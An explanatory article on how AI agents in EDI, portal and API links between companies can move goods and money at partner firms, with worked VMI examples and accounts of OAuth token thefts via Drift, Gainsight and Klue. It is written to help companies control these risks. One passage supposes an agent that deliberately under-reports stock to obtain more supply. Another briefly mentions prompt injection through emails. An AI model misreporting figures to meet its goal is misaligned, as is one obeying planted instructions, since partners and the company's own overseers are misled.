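# How AI agents in one company can affect another through business-to-business integrations, and how to control the boundary

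## How companies connect their systems, and where AI agents enter

Business-to-business integration connects the computer systems of separate companies so that orders, stock figures, invoices and customer records pass between them automatically. Industry groups developed the main document formats between the 1970s and the 1990s, and for decades each company's software handled incoming documents by fixed rules that programmers had written. Companies are now adding AI agents to their links with partners, which include suppliers, customers, software providers and any other company at the other end of a link. An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a step, acts through tools (a database query, an email account, a web browser), observes the result and repeats. When an agent writes or acts on the messages between companies, its choices can change what a partner buys, makes, ships,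 pays or discloses.

One company's data can change what another company's systems do without a break-in or a malfunction. For example, some suppliers sell through Walmart's website and ship to the shopper themselves. According to Walmart's *DSV Onboarding*, a help page for these suppliers, they can stop orders for any item by setting its inventory to zero and uploading the stock file. If an AI agent maintains that file and wrongly enters a zero, orders for that item also stop.

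### One order, document by document

The oldest of these links is electronic data interchange (EDI), the exchange of business documents in a fixed format that computers process directly. It remains in heavy use. OpenText, which runs EDI networks, helps companies exchange more than 31 billion transactions a year, according to Morley (2025), in *Agentic EDI*. X12, a US standards body, gives each type of document a number, and an order between a retailer and a supplier typically involves these:

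| Number | Document | Sender |
|---|---|---|
| 852 | Product activity data (sales and stock) | Retailer |
| 850 | Purchase order | Retailer |
| 855 | Purchase order acknowledgment | Supplier |
| 856 | Ship notice | Supplier |
| 810 | Invoice | Supplier |
| 820 | Payment order or remittance advice | Retailer |
| 997 | Functional acknowledgment (a receipt) | Whichever company received the last document |

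The stock report comes first. Kroger's *852 Product Activity Data* (2025), a guide for suppliers to its Harris Teeter supermarkets, includes a sample report for the week of 19 to 25 November 2025. One line reads `SDQ*CA*92*1003*2*1004*3`, which means 2 cases (`CA`) at location 1003 and 3 at location 1004, identified by the buyer's own location codes (`92`). The line before it marks these as quantities sold. Further lines show 26 and 18 cases available at the two locations, and 30 cases at each on order but not yet received. Stedi's *EDI 852 Product Activity Data*, an explainer from an EDI vendor, describes a retailer that sends the document daily.

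A code at the top of Kroger's sample marks it "Notification Only", and nothing in it orders any goods. Yet X12 defines the purpose of the 852 as enabling the partner to "plan and ship, or propose inventory replenishment quantities". Shipping on the strength of the report alone is the basis of vendor-managed inventory (VMI), an arrangement in which the supplier decides when to restock the customer, using stock and sales data the customer sends. A simple restocking rule is:

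shipment = target level − (stock available + stock on order)

Suppose a supplier keeps location 1003 at a target of 80 cases. With 26 available and 30 on order, the rule sends 24. If a reporting fault turned the 26 into a 2, the rule would send 48, twice as many, and nobody at the retailer would have ordered them. (The target is invented for the illustration; the stock figures are Kroger's.)

Without VMI, the retailer issues a purchase order, the 850. As X12's *Supply Chain* explains, the two companies have usually exchanged product data beforehand, so the order can consist of identifiers, a quantity, a price, and a delivery place and date, with little or no free text. The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, transmits its 850s every hour, seven days a week, according to GSA's *Vendor Electronic Data Interchange (EDI) Shipping Instructions*. At the supplier,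 EDI software translates the order and posts it directly into the company's business system, the software that holds its orders, stock and accounts. IBM's *What is EDI integration?* says the purpose is to remove the need to re-key anything.

The supplier then sends back two replies. The 997 confirms only that the order arrived in usable form, and GSA requires it within 24 hours. The supplier's order system sends the 855 after processing the order, and this reply can accept the order or propose changes. Either side can still amend the order until an agreed cut-off. According to X12, the purchase order process establishes the contract between the parties.

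When the goods leave, the supplier sends the 856, which lists the shipment's contents and the markings on each case or pallet. How closely the retailer checks the shipment depends on the supplier's track record. If the supplier is new to the process, X12 expects the receiving staff to check most or all of the containers against the notice. Once past shipments have matched their notices, the retailer's system can mark the order complete from the electronic record, and the goods go into stock without further handling. This is a sensible way to save work, but the retailer's trust is based on notices that one particular process produced. If the supplier handed its ship notices to a new AI agent, the retailer would still trust them because of the old software's record, at least until the first mismatch came to light.

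The retailer's software compares the supplier's invoice, the 810, with the open order. Staff raise any discrepancy with the supplier, and valid invoices go into the queue for payment. The retailer then uses an 820 to instruct its bank to pay, to tell the supplier which invoices the payment covers, or both.

By design, people get involved in this sequence mainly when something fails to match. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 161-2, Electronic Data Interchange (EDI)* (1996), from the US standards institute NIST, defined EDI partly by the absence of people from normal message processing, with human involvement reserved for errors, quality review and special situations. Acting on an incoming message before anyone has reviewed it is usually called unattended processing. An AI agent on an EDI link therefore joins a channel from which companies removed routine human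 review decades ago. Most of the risk comes from combining the agent with unattended processing, because a partner's system will process a well-formed order for the wrong quantity just as it would a correct one.

### Portals and APIs

Many suppliers use a supplier portal instead of EDI software. This is a website where they see a buyer's orders, confirm deliveries and submit invoices. In Infor's *Supplier Portal*, a supplier with the buyer's authorisation can change the confirmed price, quantity and delivery date of an order, reject all or part of it, and create shipping notices. Walmart's *SPM Support* describes a portal where suppliers of goods that Walmart uses itself, rather than resells, turn order data into an invoice. Portals also give suppliers information from the buyer. Walmart's *Getting Started in Supplier One* lists forecasts of store demand, daily inventory records and charges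 for late or incomplete deliveries. A supplier that plans production from those forecasts is exposed to errors in them, even if its own systems work correctly.

A portal works only as fast as a person can click through its pages. An application programming interface (API) avoids that limit by giving one program a defined way to request data or actions from another. With Amazon's *Vendor Retail Procurement Orders API*, a supplier's program can retrieve Amazon's purchase orders and accept or reject them. For orders that suppliers ship directly to shoppers, Amazon's *Vendor Direct Fulfillment Orders API v1 Reference* sets a default limit of ten acknowledgment requests per second, or 36,000 in the hour between two of GSA's batches. Each request may cover several orders. Walmart's *New API Releases* (2025) offered suppliers near-real-time invoice and payment data in place of reports they had been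 downloading by hand. A program calling an API presents a credential, often an OAuth token, which lets an application use part of an account without the account's password.

The channels overlap. A company may receive orders by EDI, move them between its own applications through APIs, and have a clerk correct delivery dates in a customer's portal. EDI can also run in near real time. X12 notes that many companies now start an EDI process when a condition is met rather than at a set hour. Links differ in how much a partner can change and how quickly, and companies settle both when they set up the link.

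### What an AI agent changes

Rule-based automation does the same thing each time it gets the same input. For example, it might accept an order for 100 cases at the agreed price and send an order with an unknown product number to a person. Even if the rules are badly written, two companies can test them with sample documents and expect the same results next month.

An AI agent can work with material that such rules cannot use, including the emails, attachments and spreadsheets in which companies do much of their business with each other. Vladimir Keil, chief executive of the procurement-agent company Lio, based his sales argument on this in an October 2026 podcast interview, which 鲍 reported in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. Keil said a business system may record an $8,000 purchase of aluminium but none of the 500 emails and 20 spreadsheets that can lie behind it. He estimated that about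 80% of procurement work happens outside such systems. That figure comes from a vendor, but it is hard to dispute that much of the work happens there.

The agent also chooses among actions. If a supplier emails that only 60 of the 100 cases will be ready by Friday, conventional EDI software has no rule for handling the message. An agent could accept the partial delivery, buy the other 40 cases elsewhere, cancel the whole order or ask whether the rest will be ready on Monday. Each option affects the supplier differently, and the supplier sees only the one the agent picked.

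The agent may respond to the same email differently next time, because language models usually generate their output by sampling from probabilities. Changing the model version or the surrounding instructions can also change its behavior. In Grannis's *Your agents are leaving the building* (2026), a discussion among Google Cloud staff, Ben McCormack remarks that traditional security models were not designed for "probabilistic agent behavior crossing trust boundaries". In testing, ten correctly handled sample orders are good evidence that a fixed rule works but much weaker evidence that an agent does. The partner company may not know that an agent has replaced the rule.

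### Where agents sit today

Agents can now be used on these links in four ways: to write outgoing messages, interpret incoming ones, operate a partner's portal, or deal directly with a partner's agent. The evidence of actual use is much stronger for some of these than for others.

The evidence is strongest for procurement negotiation, where one agent both writes the offers and interprets the supplier's replies. This practice predates today's agents. ProcureCon Supply Chain, citing the *Harvard Business Review*, describes a three-month pilot at Walmart Canada with 89 suppliers, in which a chatbot from the company Pactum reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. Pactum later said its technology had helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once, for an average saving of 3%, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*.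 These older results are good evidence that a large buyer will delegate small contracts to software, but poor evidence of how today's agents behave.

Figures on current use come mostly from the companies that sell the agents. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* claims more than 50 large companies as customers, with $55 billion of spending under management, and credits Honeywell with over 2,500 autonomous negotiations. Pactum says the customer's staff set the limits and approvals and handle the exceptions. Academic work provides little independent confirmation so far. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) states that Walmart has deployed Pactum's agents across thousands of suppliers, but cites Pactum's own website. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, also treats agents that negotiate terms and close deals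 as an established fact. Given the named customers and several years of reports, it is reasonable to accept that the deployments exist, but the savings and the degree of autonomy are less certain.

No customer begins with a fully autonomous negotiating agent, Keil said in the interview 鲍 reported, because none trusts the technology on the first day. By his account, Lio's agent proposes a move in each round and a person approves it. As customers gain confidence, they widen the agent's authority from purchases of a few thousand dollars to tens and even hundreds of thousands, while engineers stay involved in the largest contracts. So a company that "uses a negotiation agent" may have anything from a drafting aid to software that closes deals alone, and its suppliers can't easily tell which they are dealing with.

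There is less evidence of AI agents inside EDI products. Morley, a marketing director at OpenText, wrote in June 2025 that agents will adjust order quantities, delivery windows and the choice of supplier, and will resolve invoice discrepancies on their own. Nearly all of the piece is about the future, it names no customers, and Morley concedes that many companies are still exploring, so it is best treated as an announcement. IBM describes a more modest use, in which AI agents help to set up and monitor links, including the mapping between a partner's document fields and a company's own. This work is important because a mapping mistake could affect every later order. Kroger's stock report, for example, uses CA for cases and EA for single items. If an agent confused the two while mapping a partner's order format, ordinary software would then process orders with quantities wrong by a factor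 of the number of items in a case.

Portals involve two kinds of agent, the portal owner's and the visitor's. Walmart introduced its own agent, Marty, in July 2025. Walmart's *All in on Agents* describes Marty as helping suppliers, sellers and advertisers with onboarding, orders and campaigns. Six months later, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported its use by advertisers, who could ask it for four kinds of advanced report. This shows that Marty is a working product, but not that it manages suppliers' orders.

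The best evidence that outside AI agents are using companies' systems is a set of rules from Amazon. Its *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* requires any AI agent that uses Amazon's services for sellers to identify itself as automated, follow a new agent policy and stop when Amazon asks. Amazon probably wrote these terms because some sellers already use agents, though the terms don't show how many do. Replies to the announcement show that the line between agents and ordinary software is already unclear. One seller, whose software fetches pending orders and returns tracking numbers, worried that "automated software" could cover these routine requests.

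Direct dealings between two companies' agents are the least documented. Ashwin Ram, also of Google Cloud, asserts in the discussion Grannis led that companies' agents already collaborate with those of partners and suppliers through shared standards such as A2A, a protocol for exchanging messages and handing over tasks, but no one in the discussion names a company that does so. Most of the evidence is experimental. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, with simulated buyers and sellers and no real goods.

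## Tracing what a partner's message can set in motion

An AI agent's message affects another company only when a system there acts on it. Controlling the boundary therefore starts with listing every integration with a partner and tracing each kind of message from its arrival to the goods or money it can move.

### Listing the links

A company that searches only for EDI connections will miss other ways its partners' data reaches its systems. Its planning software may take a customer's forecasts from a shared spreadsheet, for example, and an agent may enter orders that arrive by email. NIST's guide *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges* covers information exchanges regardless of the technology used. For a company with AI agents, the places to look include the partner profiles in its EDI software, the user lists of its portals, the API keys and OAuth tokens it has issued to outsiders,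 and everything its agents read.

NIST is mainly concerned with protecting information as it moves between organisations. To trace effects as well, the company needs to record five things about each link:

- what the partner can send, including changes to existing records
- which system acts on it, and which other systems act on the result
- whether processing is unattended
- the largest effect the link could have before a person notices
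- whether anyone can undo that effect, and until when

One setting often determines whether processing is unattended. According to Infor's *Receiving an EDI Purchase Order (850/ORDERS)*, staff using one of the company's business systems can review a customer's orders and post them by hand, or the Auto-Post option in that customer's profile can post them automatically. The same system can therefore handle two customers' orders differently. A manager who remembers approving one customer's orders may wrongly assume that someone approves every customer's orders, so it is worth checking every profile.

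The largest effect is harder to establish, but a rough estimate is:

largest effect = effect of one message × messages per hour × hours until a person looks

Suppose a supplier receives orders every hour through the weekend, as GSA's suppliers do, and accepts up to 500 cases per order at $40 a case. At 6 p.m. on Friday a customer's agent starts repeating its order. If nobody looks until 8 a.m. on Monday, the agent can place 62 orders worth $1.24 million. The supplier's stock, its production capacity or the customer's credit limit may end the run sooner, in which case the lowest of these limits is the figure to write down. (The prices and quantities are invented.)

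The most useful way to record whether an effect can be undone is to give a deadline, such as "until the truck leaves". Cancelling an order in one's own system doesn't cancel what a partner has done about it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that a company cannot reverse a commitment on its own once the commitment has crossed to another organisation. It needs the partner's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the law, all of which work at human speed or slower. Meanwhile the partner may be shipping goods, allocating stock or committing its own subcontractors.

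Outgoing messages belong on the list too, but a company needs its partners' help to trace their effects. A retailer can't tell from its own systems, for instance, that a supplier ships goods based on the retailer's stock reports. The retailer has to ask each partner which of its documents trigger automatic action, and ask again when the partner changes its software.

### From message to effect

Infor's software for distributors turns purchase orders that arrive without fatal errors into sales orders "without user intervention", according to Infor's *EDI 850 inbound Purchase Order*. Oracle's *Understanding Inbound Customer Orders* describes another widely used system, which creates the sales order, prices it, commits stock to it, checks whether any condition requires a hold, and creates a request to the warehouse. If any line contains an error, the program leaves the whole order unprocessed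 and alerts an employee. An order for ten times the intended quantity contains no such error, although a hold condition such as a credit limit might still stop it.

When a supplier assembles goods to order, a partner's message can affect the factory. SAP, the German software company, describes a set-up in which each new sales order automatically creates an assembly order. Depending on the product's settings, this is either a planned order, which is only a proposal, or a production order. The system then works out which components are needed and checks whether they are available. A quotation or even an inquiry can also create an assembly order. So if a customer's agent asks for delivery dates on 20 versions of a machine, and the supplier's system records each question as an inquiry, the agent could create 20 assembly orders without buying anything.

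Whether a correction helps depends on how far the work has gone. In SAP's system, a change to the sales order takes effect immediately in a planned order, but it takes effect in a production order only if that order's status allows it. The customer may therefore correct the quantity in the supplier's sales records while the factory continues to build the old quantity.

**Ship notices.** SAP's *Processing Goods Receipt* explains that a ship notice creates a record in the customer's system called an inbound delivery, which the warehouse system uses as the basis for later tasks such as moving pallets to their shelves. The same record can feed a forecast of the warehouse's workload. According to SAP's *Performing Preprocessing*, this forecast uses the planned delivery time and is only for planning. A manager or a separate scheduling program still has to turn it into a shift. Walmart wants ship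 notices partly to improve labour planning, according to Spaulding's *ASNs and PO Accuracy in the Supplier Quality Excellence Program (SQEP)*.

If a supplier's agent announces a truck that never comes, the customer may pay a crew to wait for it. People will notice that day, so the loss is probably limited to a shift's wages. Warehouse workers can also catch a wrong quantity, because they confirm what they have moved and enter a code for any difference. That check is lost if the customer books goods into stock from the supplier's notice alone.

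An invoice leads to payment once it matches the buyer's records. Infor's *Trade invoice matching* describes software that compares the product number, the quantity received and the cost. If the differences fall within the company's tolerances, the system reconciles the invoice automatically. Otherwise a person has to review it.

This three-way match of order, receipt and invoice is a strong check when the buyer's own staff record the receipt. Staff can do this in the purchasing software of Premier, a US health-care company, but an incoming ship notice can also create the receipt, according to Premier's *EDI Purchase Orders, Confirmations, and Invoice Matching*. In that case, the supplier has written two of the three documents. Suppose a customer orders 100 cases and the supplier ships 60, but the supplier's agent fills in both the ship notice and the invoice from the original order. All three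 documents then show 100 cases, and the customer pays for 40 it never received. A newer tool would not necessarily catch this. Sage Intacct's *Intelligent 3-way matching with AP Automation* describes AI-driven matching, part of a 2026 release, that flags differences in quantity and price for reviewers, but there are no such differences between these documents.

A change of bank details on a supplier portal can do more harm than a false invoice, because it redirects payment of genuine invoices. Payment software typically takes the account number from the supplier's record. If the portal writes a new number straight into that record, the next payment run sends the money there, and the order, receipt and invoice still match. The buyer may not find out until the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, and by then several payments may have gone to the wrong account. The record is quick to correct,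 but recovering the money depends on whether it is still in the account and whether the receiving bank cooperates.

An API call can take effect within a second. Suppose a reseller's agent needs 100 units and reserves that many at each of three suppliers while it compares delivery dates, then buys from one. The other two can easily release their stock, but they may already have turned away customers who wanted it.

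Another company's agent can affect a company's prices without sending it a message. Reid and colleagues mention retail systems from vendors such as Revionics that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. If a competitor's agent lists a $199 product at $19.90, such a system might lower the retailer's price in response. The retailer can restore its price at once but may have to honour orders it has already accepted. A company's inventory of links should therefore include data its software fetches from other companies, even rivals with which it has no agreement.

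The table below is for an invented manufacturer that supplies retailers and also sells through its own website. The EDI row uses the weekend example above.

| Link | What the partner can send | What acts on it | Unattended? | Largest effect before a person notices | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDI | Purchase order | Order system, then production planning | Yes | 62 orders worth $1.24 million over a weekend | Until production starts |
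| VMI | Stock report | Replenishment program | Yes | An unwanted shipment after each false report, or an empty shelf | Shipment: until the truck leaves, then only by a return. Lost sales: no |
| Portal | New bank details for a supplier | Supplier record, then payment run | The change, yes. A person approves the payment run but sees only totals | All payments to that supplier until it complains | Only if the bank can recover the money |
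| API | Stock reservation | Order system | Yes | All unsold stock, within minutes | Reservation: yes. Customers turned away: no |
| API | New component price | Pricing software for the website | Yes | A night's sales at the wrong price | Future sales only, unless the terms allow cancellation |

A plain "yes" or "no" can mislead because it doesn't show whether the reviewer sees the thing that could be wrong. In the portal row, a person does approve the payments, but the total they see is correct to the cent.

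### A stock report with a missing zero

The earlier VMI example used a single target level, but many arrangements set a minimum and a maximum. In Oracle's *Replenishment Status*, the software adds the stock on hand to the quantity on order and compares the sum with both limits. If the sum is below the minimum, the item needs restocking.

Take a product with a minimum of 400 units and a maximum of 1,000, and suppose the supplier always restocks to the maximum. The retailer has 700 units and nothing on order, so nothing should ship. The retailer's AI agent leaves off a zero and reports 70:

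shipment = 1,000 − (70 + 0) = 930

stock after delivery = 700 + 930 = 1,630

The retailer now has 630 units more than the agreed maximum, ignoring any sales while the truck was on the road. Oracle's *Inventory Transactions*, a guide to one of its older business systems, shows how a supplier's software can get from the report to the shipment:

1. If the report is marked as a replacement count, the program overwrites the supplier's record of the retailer's stock, changing 700 to 70.
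2. It enters an adjustment of −630 units in the item ledger and, where needed, creates matching entries for the supplier's accounts.
3. It compares the new figure with the reorder point, which is 400 here.
4. A one-letter code in the report's header record determines what happens next. The program can create a sales order, suggest a purchase from another vendor, or list the item so that an employee can inform the customer.

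If the code calls for a sales order, the program calculates the quantity itself. The retailer's message contains no order quantity, so a rule that rejects unusually large incoming orders would not apply. Oracle advises running the program in trial mode first, and tells staff to review the accounting entries before posting them. But the supplier can also set the program to submit the sales order automatically, in which case a person might examine the 630-unit adjustment in the accounts after the 930 units have left.

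A repeated error does more damage. While the shipment is on its way, another report of 70 triggers nothing more, because the 930 units on order bring the total to 1,000. After the delivery, an agent that always drops the last digit reports 1,630 units as 163, and the supplier sends another 837. Ignoring sales, the supplier makes five shipments in all before the reported figure rises above the minimum. The agent then reports 451 units, and the retailer has 4,510. The estimate of the largest effect should therefore allow for an error that continues, as software errors tend to do.

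The opposite error, reporting too much stock, is harder to notice because neither company receives an unexpected truck or invoice. Suppose the retailer has 300 units, which is below the minimum, so the supplier should send 700. If the agent reports 3,000, the supplier sends nothing. At sales of 50 a day, the retailer runs out in six days, and the empty shelf may be the first sign of trouble. If delivery takes two days, a corrected report has to reach the supplier by the fourth day to prevent the shortage.

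The mistake can become permanent. Oracle's program can take an opening balance and then subtract the sales that the retailer reports. If the agent sends one false count of 3,000 and only sales after that, the supplier's figure falls by 50 a day to 2,700 and stops there, because the retailer has nothing left to sell. The figure never reaches the minimum of 400, so deliveries won't restart without a new count.

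A supplier's agent can cause the same problems from its side of the link. Oracle's *Vendor-Managed Inventory Components* describes a process in which the supplier can set the minimum and maximum itself, on a portal or through an API. When stock runs low, the supplier creates a replenishment request, which the buyer's system turns into a purchase requisition and then, automatically or after a manual step, into a purchase order. If the agent entered a maximum of 10,000 for the product above when stock stood at 300, it could request 9,700 units. Because the buyer's own system would issue the order, anyone who looked at it later might think the buyer had decided to stock up. If the agent instead entered a minimum of zero, Oracle's software would suspend replenishment of the item.

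### Four causes of the same message

Suppose a supplier's planner does become suspicious of the 70. It could have come about in at least four ways, which call for different responses.

The simplest explanation is an error. The agent may have dropped a digit, read the wrong row of a spreadsheet or used last month's file. Or it may have correctly reported 70 cases of ten, and the supplier misread this as 70 items. Reid and colleagues describe this as a silent failure, because each side acts on its own interpretation. They note that a shared message format doesn't prevent it, because two companies can use the same field for a deadline and mean different things by it.

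A badly specified goal can produce the same figure without any slip. Suppose the retailer has told its agent that the product must never run out. The agent can work out from past reports and deliveries that low figures bring more stock, so it starts to report them. In the agent's records, this would look like success. Reid and colleagues include misreported need among the deceptive strategies that agents may adopt when they compete for a resource, but the experiments they cite for such behaviour are simulations, so it remains a plausible risk on a real VMI link.

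An outsider could also manipulate the agent by placing an instruction in an email or delivery note that it reads before compiling the report, a technique known as prompt injection. In that case, the retailer's goal for the agent and its stock data would both be sound. Finally, the report may not have come from the agent. A thief with a stolen credential for the retailer's account can send it directly, perhaps hoping to intercept the goods.

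Misdiagnosing the cause wastes time while the link stays open. If the retailer switches off its agent, a thief who has the credential can keep using it. If the retailer replaces the credential, an agent with a bad goal will use the new one. Correcting the stock figure by hand fixes one mistake, but an agent that is still reading the planted instruction may send 70 again tomorrow.

The retailer holds most of the evidence: the physical count, the agent's instructions, the text it read and the login records. The supplier has only the message. Reid and colleagues warn that each organisation's logs stay on its own side of the boundary and are not linked unless the companies have arranged it. A long series of reports might offer a clue, since careless errors should make some figures too high and others too low, while an agent trying to get more stock would report figures that are too low. But a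 fault that always drops a zero would also produce low figures.

The automatic checks on the link don't help with this, because all four causes produce a well-formed message. IBM describes EDI validation as a check that documents comply with the standard and with the partner's own guidelines. Such a check can confirm that the stock field contains a number and that the product code has the right length, but it would accept both 70 and 700. To catch the false figure, the supplier needs a plausibility check, which compares the report with other information such as yesterday's stock and sales.

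The 997 receipt adds nothing on this point because it reports only the result of a format check, which X12's *Functional Acknowledgment* calls "syntactical analysis". In one of X12's examples, the recipient accepts one purchase order and reports a fault in another because its date segment contains an invalid code. An order with the wrong quantity but a valid date would have passed the check. The retailer's agent could even mistake the 997 for confirmation that its figure was right.

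Checking the sender doesn't distinguish between the causes either. The software in Oracle's *Streamline B2B* verifies senders as well as files, which should stop a stranger without credentials. But in three of the four cases the message does come from the retailer, and in the fourth the thief has a credential the software accepts.

Companies sometimes relax the format checks as well. Oracle's software can ignore specified errors from a supplier that cannot fully follow the standard, so that processing continues. Nanonets' *Order Management*, a product page for an AI agent that converts incoming purchase orders into sales or production orders, advertises that when a malformed file arrives, the agent reads it as a person would and "produces the order anyway". This could keep a trivial formatting fault from blocking a customer's order, but a damaged file that would once have waited for an employee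 can now lead to a shipment based on the agent's best guess.

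## Break-ins through trusted connections

A thief with a stolen credential was one of the four possible sources of the false stock report. Since at least 2013, many real attackers have similarly entered companies through access that those companies had given to a supplier or software provider. People carried out most of these break-ins, and they took data. The cases show how far a partner's access can reach, but not how an AI agent behaves when it acts on its own. That reach still matters for agents, because a credential gives the same permissions to whoever holds it. If a thief can export every customer record with a partner's credential, so can the partner's own agent after a bad instruction.

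### The supplier's login at Target

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from Target, a US retailer, along with contact details for up to 70 million people. Target said the attackers had used a supplier's stolen login. Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, then said that it too was the victim of a cyberattack, and that it used its connection to Target only for billing, submitting contracts and managing projects.

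Two steps in the story are less certain. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported, citing unnamed sources, that malware in an email had captured Fazio's login. Target has not publicly explained in full how the attackers got from a supplier's billing connection to the checkout terminals. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee, who pieced the attack together from public reports in March 2014, concluded that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems from the rest of its network.

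Fazio may have been careless with its login, but only Target could have restricted that login to its intended purpose. A company reviewing a supplier's account should test what the account can access, because the contract will list only the account's purpose.

### How an OAuth token works

Much of today's business software connects through OAuth tokens instead of passwords. Three large thefts in 2025 and 2026 exploited such tokens, and all three involved Salesforce, whose cloud software holds companies' customer records, sales notes and support cases. The attackers got in through smaller software providers that Salesforce's customers had connected to their accounts. One of these was Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft. Connecting Drift to Salesforce works roughly like this:

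1. An administrator at the customer clicks "Connect Account" in Drift's settings, logs in to Salesforce and authorises the connection. The scopes might cover only contacts, or everything the administrator can see.
2. Salesforce issues two tokens to Drift. The access token works for a limited time, often a few hours, and the refresh token lets Drift obtain a new access token without asking the administrator again.
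3. Drift stores both tokens on its own servers and attaches the access token to every request. Salesforce checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request.
4. The connection lasts until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it. The customer can revoke its own, while Drift or Salesforce can cancel the tokens of all customers at once.

Nobody enters a password after the first step, so multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, protects the administrator's login but none of the requests that follow. Ordinary OAuth tokens are also bearer tokens, so Salesforce accepts them from anyone who presents them. The customer's data is therefore only as safe as the vendor's servers, which the customer can't inspect. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by the security firm SpecterOps, makes this point about Drift's customers, who had "extended their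 trust boundary outward into Salesloft's cloud", mostly without realising it.

Some integrations use an API key instead, a fixed code that the customer copies from one service into another. During the Drift incident, Salesloft cancelled the OAuth tokens itself, but according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, customers who had connected other services by API key had to revoke each key at the service concerned. An inventory of integrations should therefore record which kind of credential each one uses.

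Attackers can also trick employees into granting them access. Microsoft describes callers who, from mid-2025, posed as IT support and talked employees into authorising a malicious app disguised as Salesforce's Data Loader, a tool for moving records in bulk. The employees logged in to the real Salesforce, so the attackers did not need to steal a password or a token. Companies can reduce this risk by letting only a few administrators approve new apps.

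### Three thefts through software providers

The attackers behind the Drift theft first broke into Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service where companies store program code. According to Salesloft, they had access to it from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. SpecterOps says the GitHub break-in gave them a way into the cloud environment because Salesloft managed secrets for its cloud systems in GitHub.

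The tokens let the attackers read customers' Salesforce data through the same interface that Drift used. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's security teams, reproduces some of the queries. The attackers first counted the records of each type, then exported them. One query requested up to 10,000 support cases. Afterwards they searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Customers sometimes paste such credentials into support cases when asking for help. A token for one company's Salesforce account could therefore lead to a break-in at that company's own customers, who might never have heard of Drift.

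The exports ran from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesloft believed at the time that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected. On 28 August, Google's investigators found that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, which suggests that the email route had stayed open for about a week after the Salesforce route closed. Larsen and colleagues then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised, which would have been the safer assumption from the start.

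Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The effects varied. Attackers stole the text of support cases from Cloudflare, an internet security company. Elastic, a search-software company, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that Drift's email integration had exposed one email account.

**Gainsight.** In November 2025 attackers used Salesforce tokens belonging to Gainsight, which makes customer-retention software. Nobody has established where the tokens came from. On 20 November, someone claiming to be the attackers emailed a file of 285 tokens to Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm Gainsight had hired. Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, writes that the oldest dated from October 2017 and the newest from August 2023. Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* (2025) reports no evidence of an active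 intruder in the company's logs, but those logs went back only a year, so they could not have shown a theft in 2023. Parameswaran says the company acted on the stricter assumption that the tokens had leaked from its own systems.

The attackers tested about 250 of the tokens on 22 October and used the working ones from 16 to 19 November. Salesforce noticed on 19 November because the requests came from internet addresses not on Gainsight's approved list, according to Krempges (2025), in *Salesforce*, a set of answers for Gainsight's customers. Salesforce responded quickly to the November activity by revoking all the integration's tokens, but the best chance to prevent the theft had come four weeks earlier, when the attackers tested the tokens.

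The size of the loss is unclear. Gainsight at first knew of three affected organisations, while Google's analysts later counted more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances (separate customer environments). Gainsight's chief executive said that only a handful of customers had data affected, according to Briefly's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert* (2025). Google's count and the chief executive's statement could both be true if Google counted instances where the tokens might have worked and he counted confirmed losses. Google's figure measures how far the attack could have reached, so it would be a mistake to report it as 200 thefts.

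The quickest detection of the three came in June 2026 at Klue, which gathers information about its customers' competitors. In 2022 Klue had created a credential for a third party in a small pilot project. The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it* reports that Klue dropped the project but never revoked the credential. On 11 June, attackers used it to add code to Klue's integration service, and the code collected customers' OAuth tokens. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) says that Salesforce warned the company on 12 June and that Klue disabled the affected systems and replaced the credentials the same morning. The investigators could not determine how the attackers had obtained the old credential.

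One day was still too long because the attackers could run so many queries in minutes. SecuriTricks' *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (2026) describes bursts of nearly a thousand queries in 15 minutes. One of the Drift attackers' queries had a limit of 2,000 records. If each query in a burst had returned that many, the burst would have yielded about two million records.

Huntress (2026), a security company and Klue customer, has published the fullest account by an affected customer. Klue's general alert of 13 June didn't say which customers the theft had affected. On 16 June, Huntress employees began to receive extortion emails. The attackers had taken business contacts, price quotes, subscription details and sales staff's notes from Huntress's Salesforce account. They had also taken a file created by a connection to Stripe, the payment company, that Huntress had installed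 but never used. The file contained nothing sensitive, but Huntress concluded from files like it that the attackers had exported everything the token could reach.

Klue has not published a count of affected customers, according to NHIMG, a site that tracks the misuse of software credentials. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from the US brokerage industry's regulator, reports that more than a dozen organisations had confirmed they were affected. A second group of extortionists gave a figure of 195, but they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) announced on 17 June that the company had disabled the Klue connection and that the problem did not stem from a flaw in its own platform. One vendor's web page describes a second Drift breach in June 2026, but Salesloft lists no such incident, so the page has probably confused Drift with Klue.

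The published accounts of all three cases describe attackers reading and copying records, but not changing them. A token that also permits changes would let its holder alter a delivery address or a contract price.

### When AI agents do the intruding

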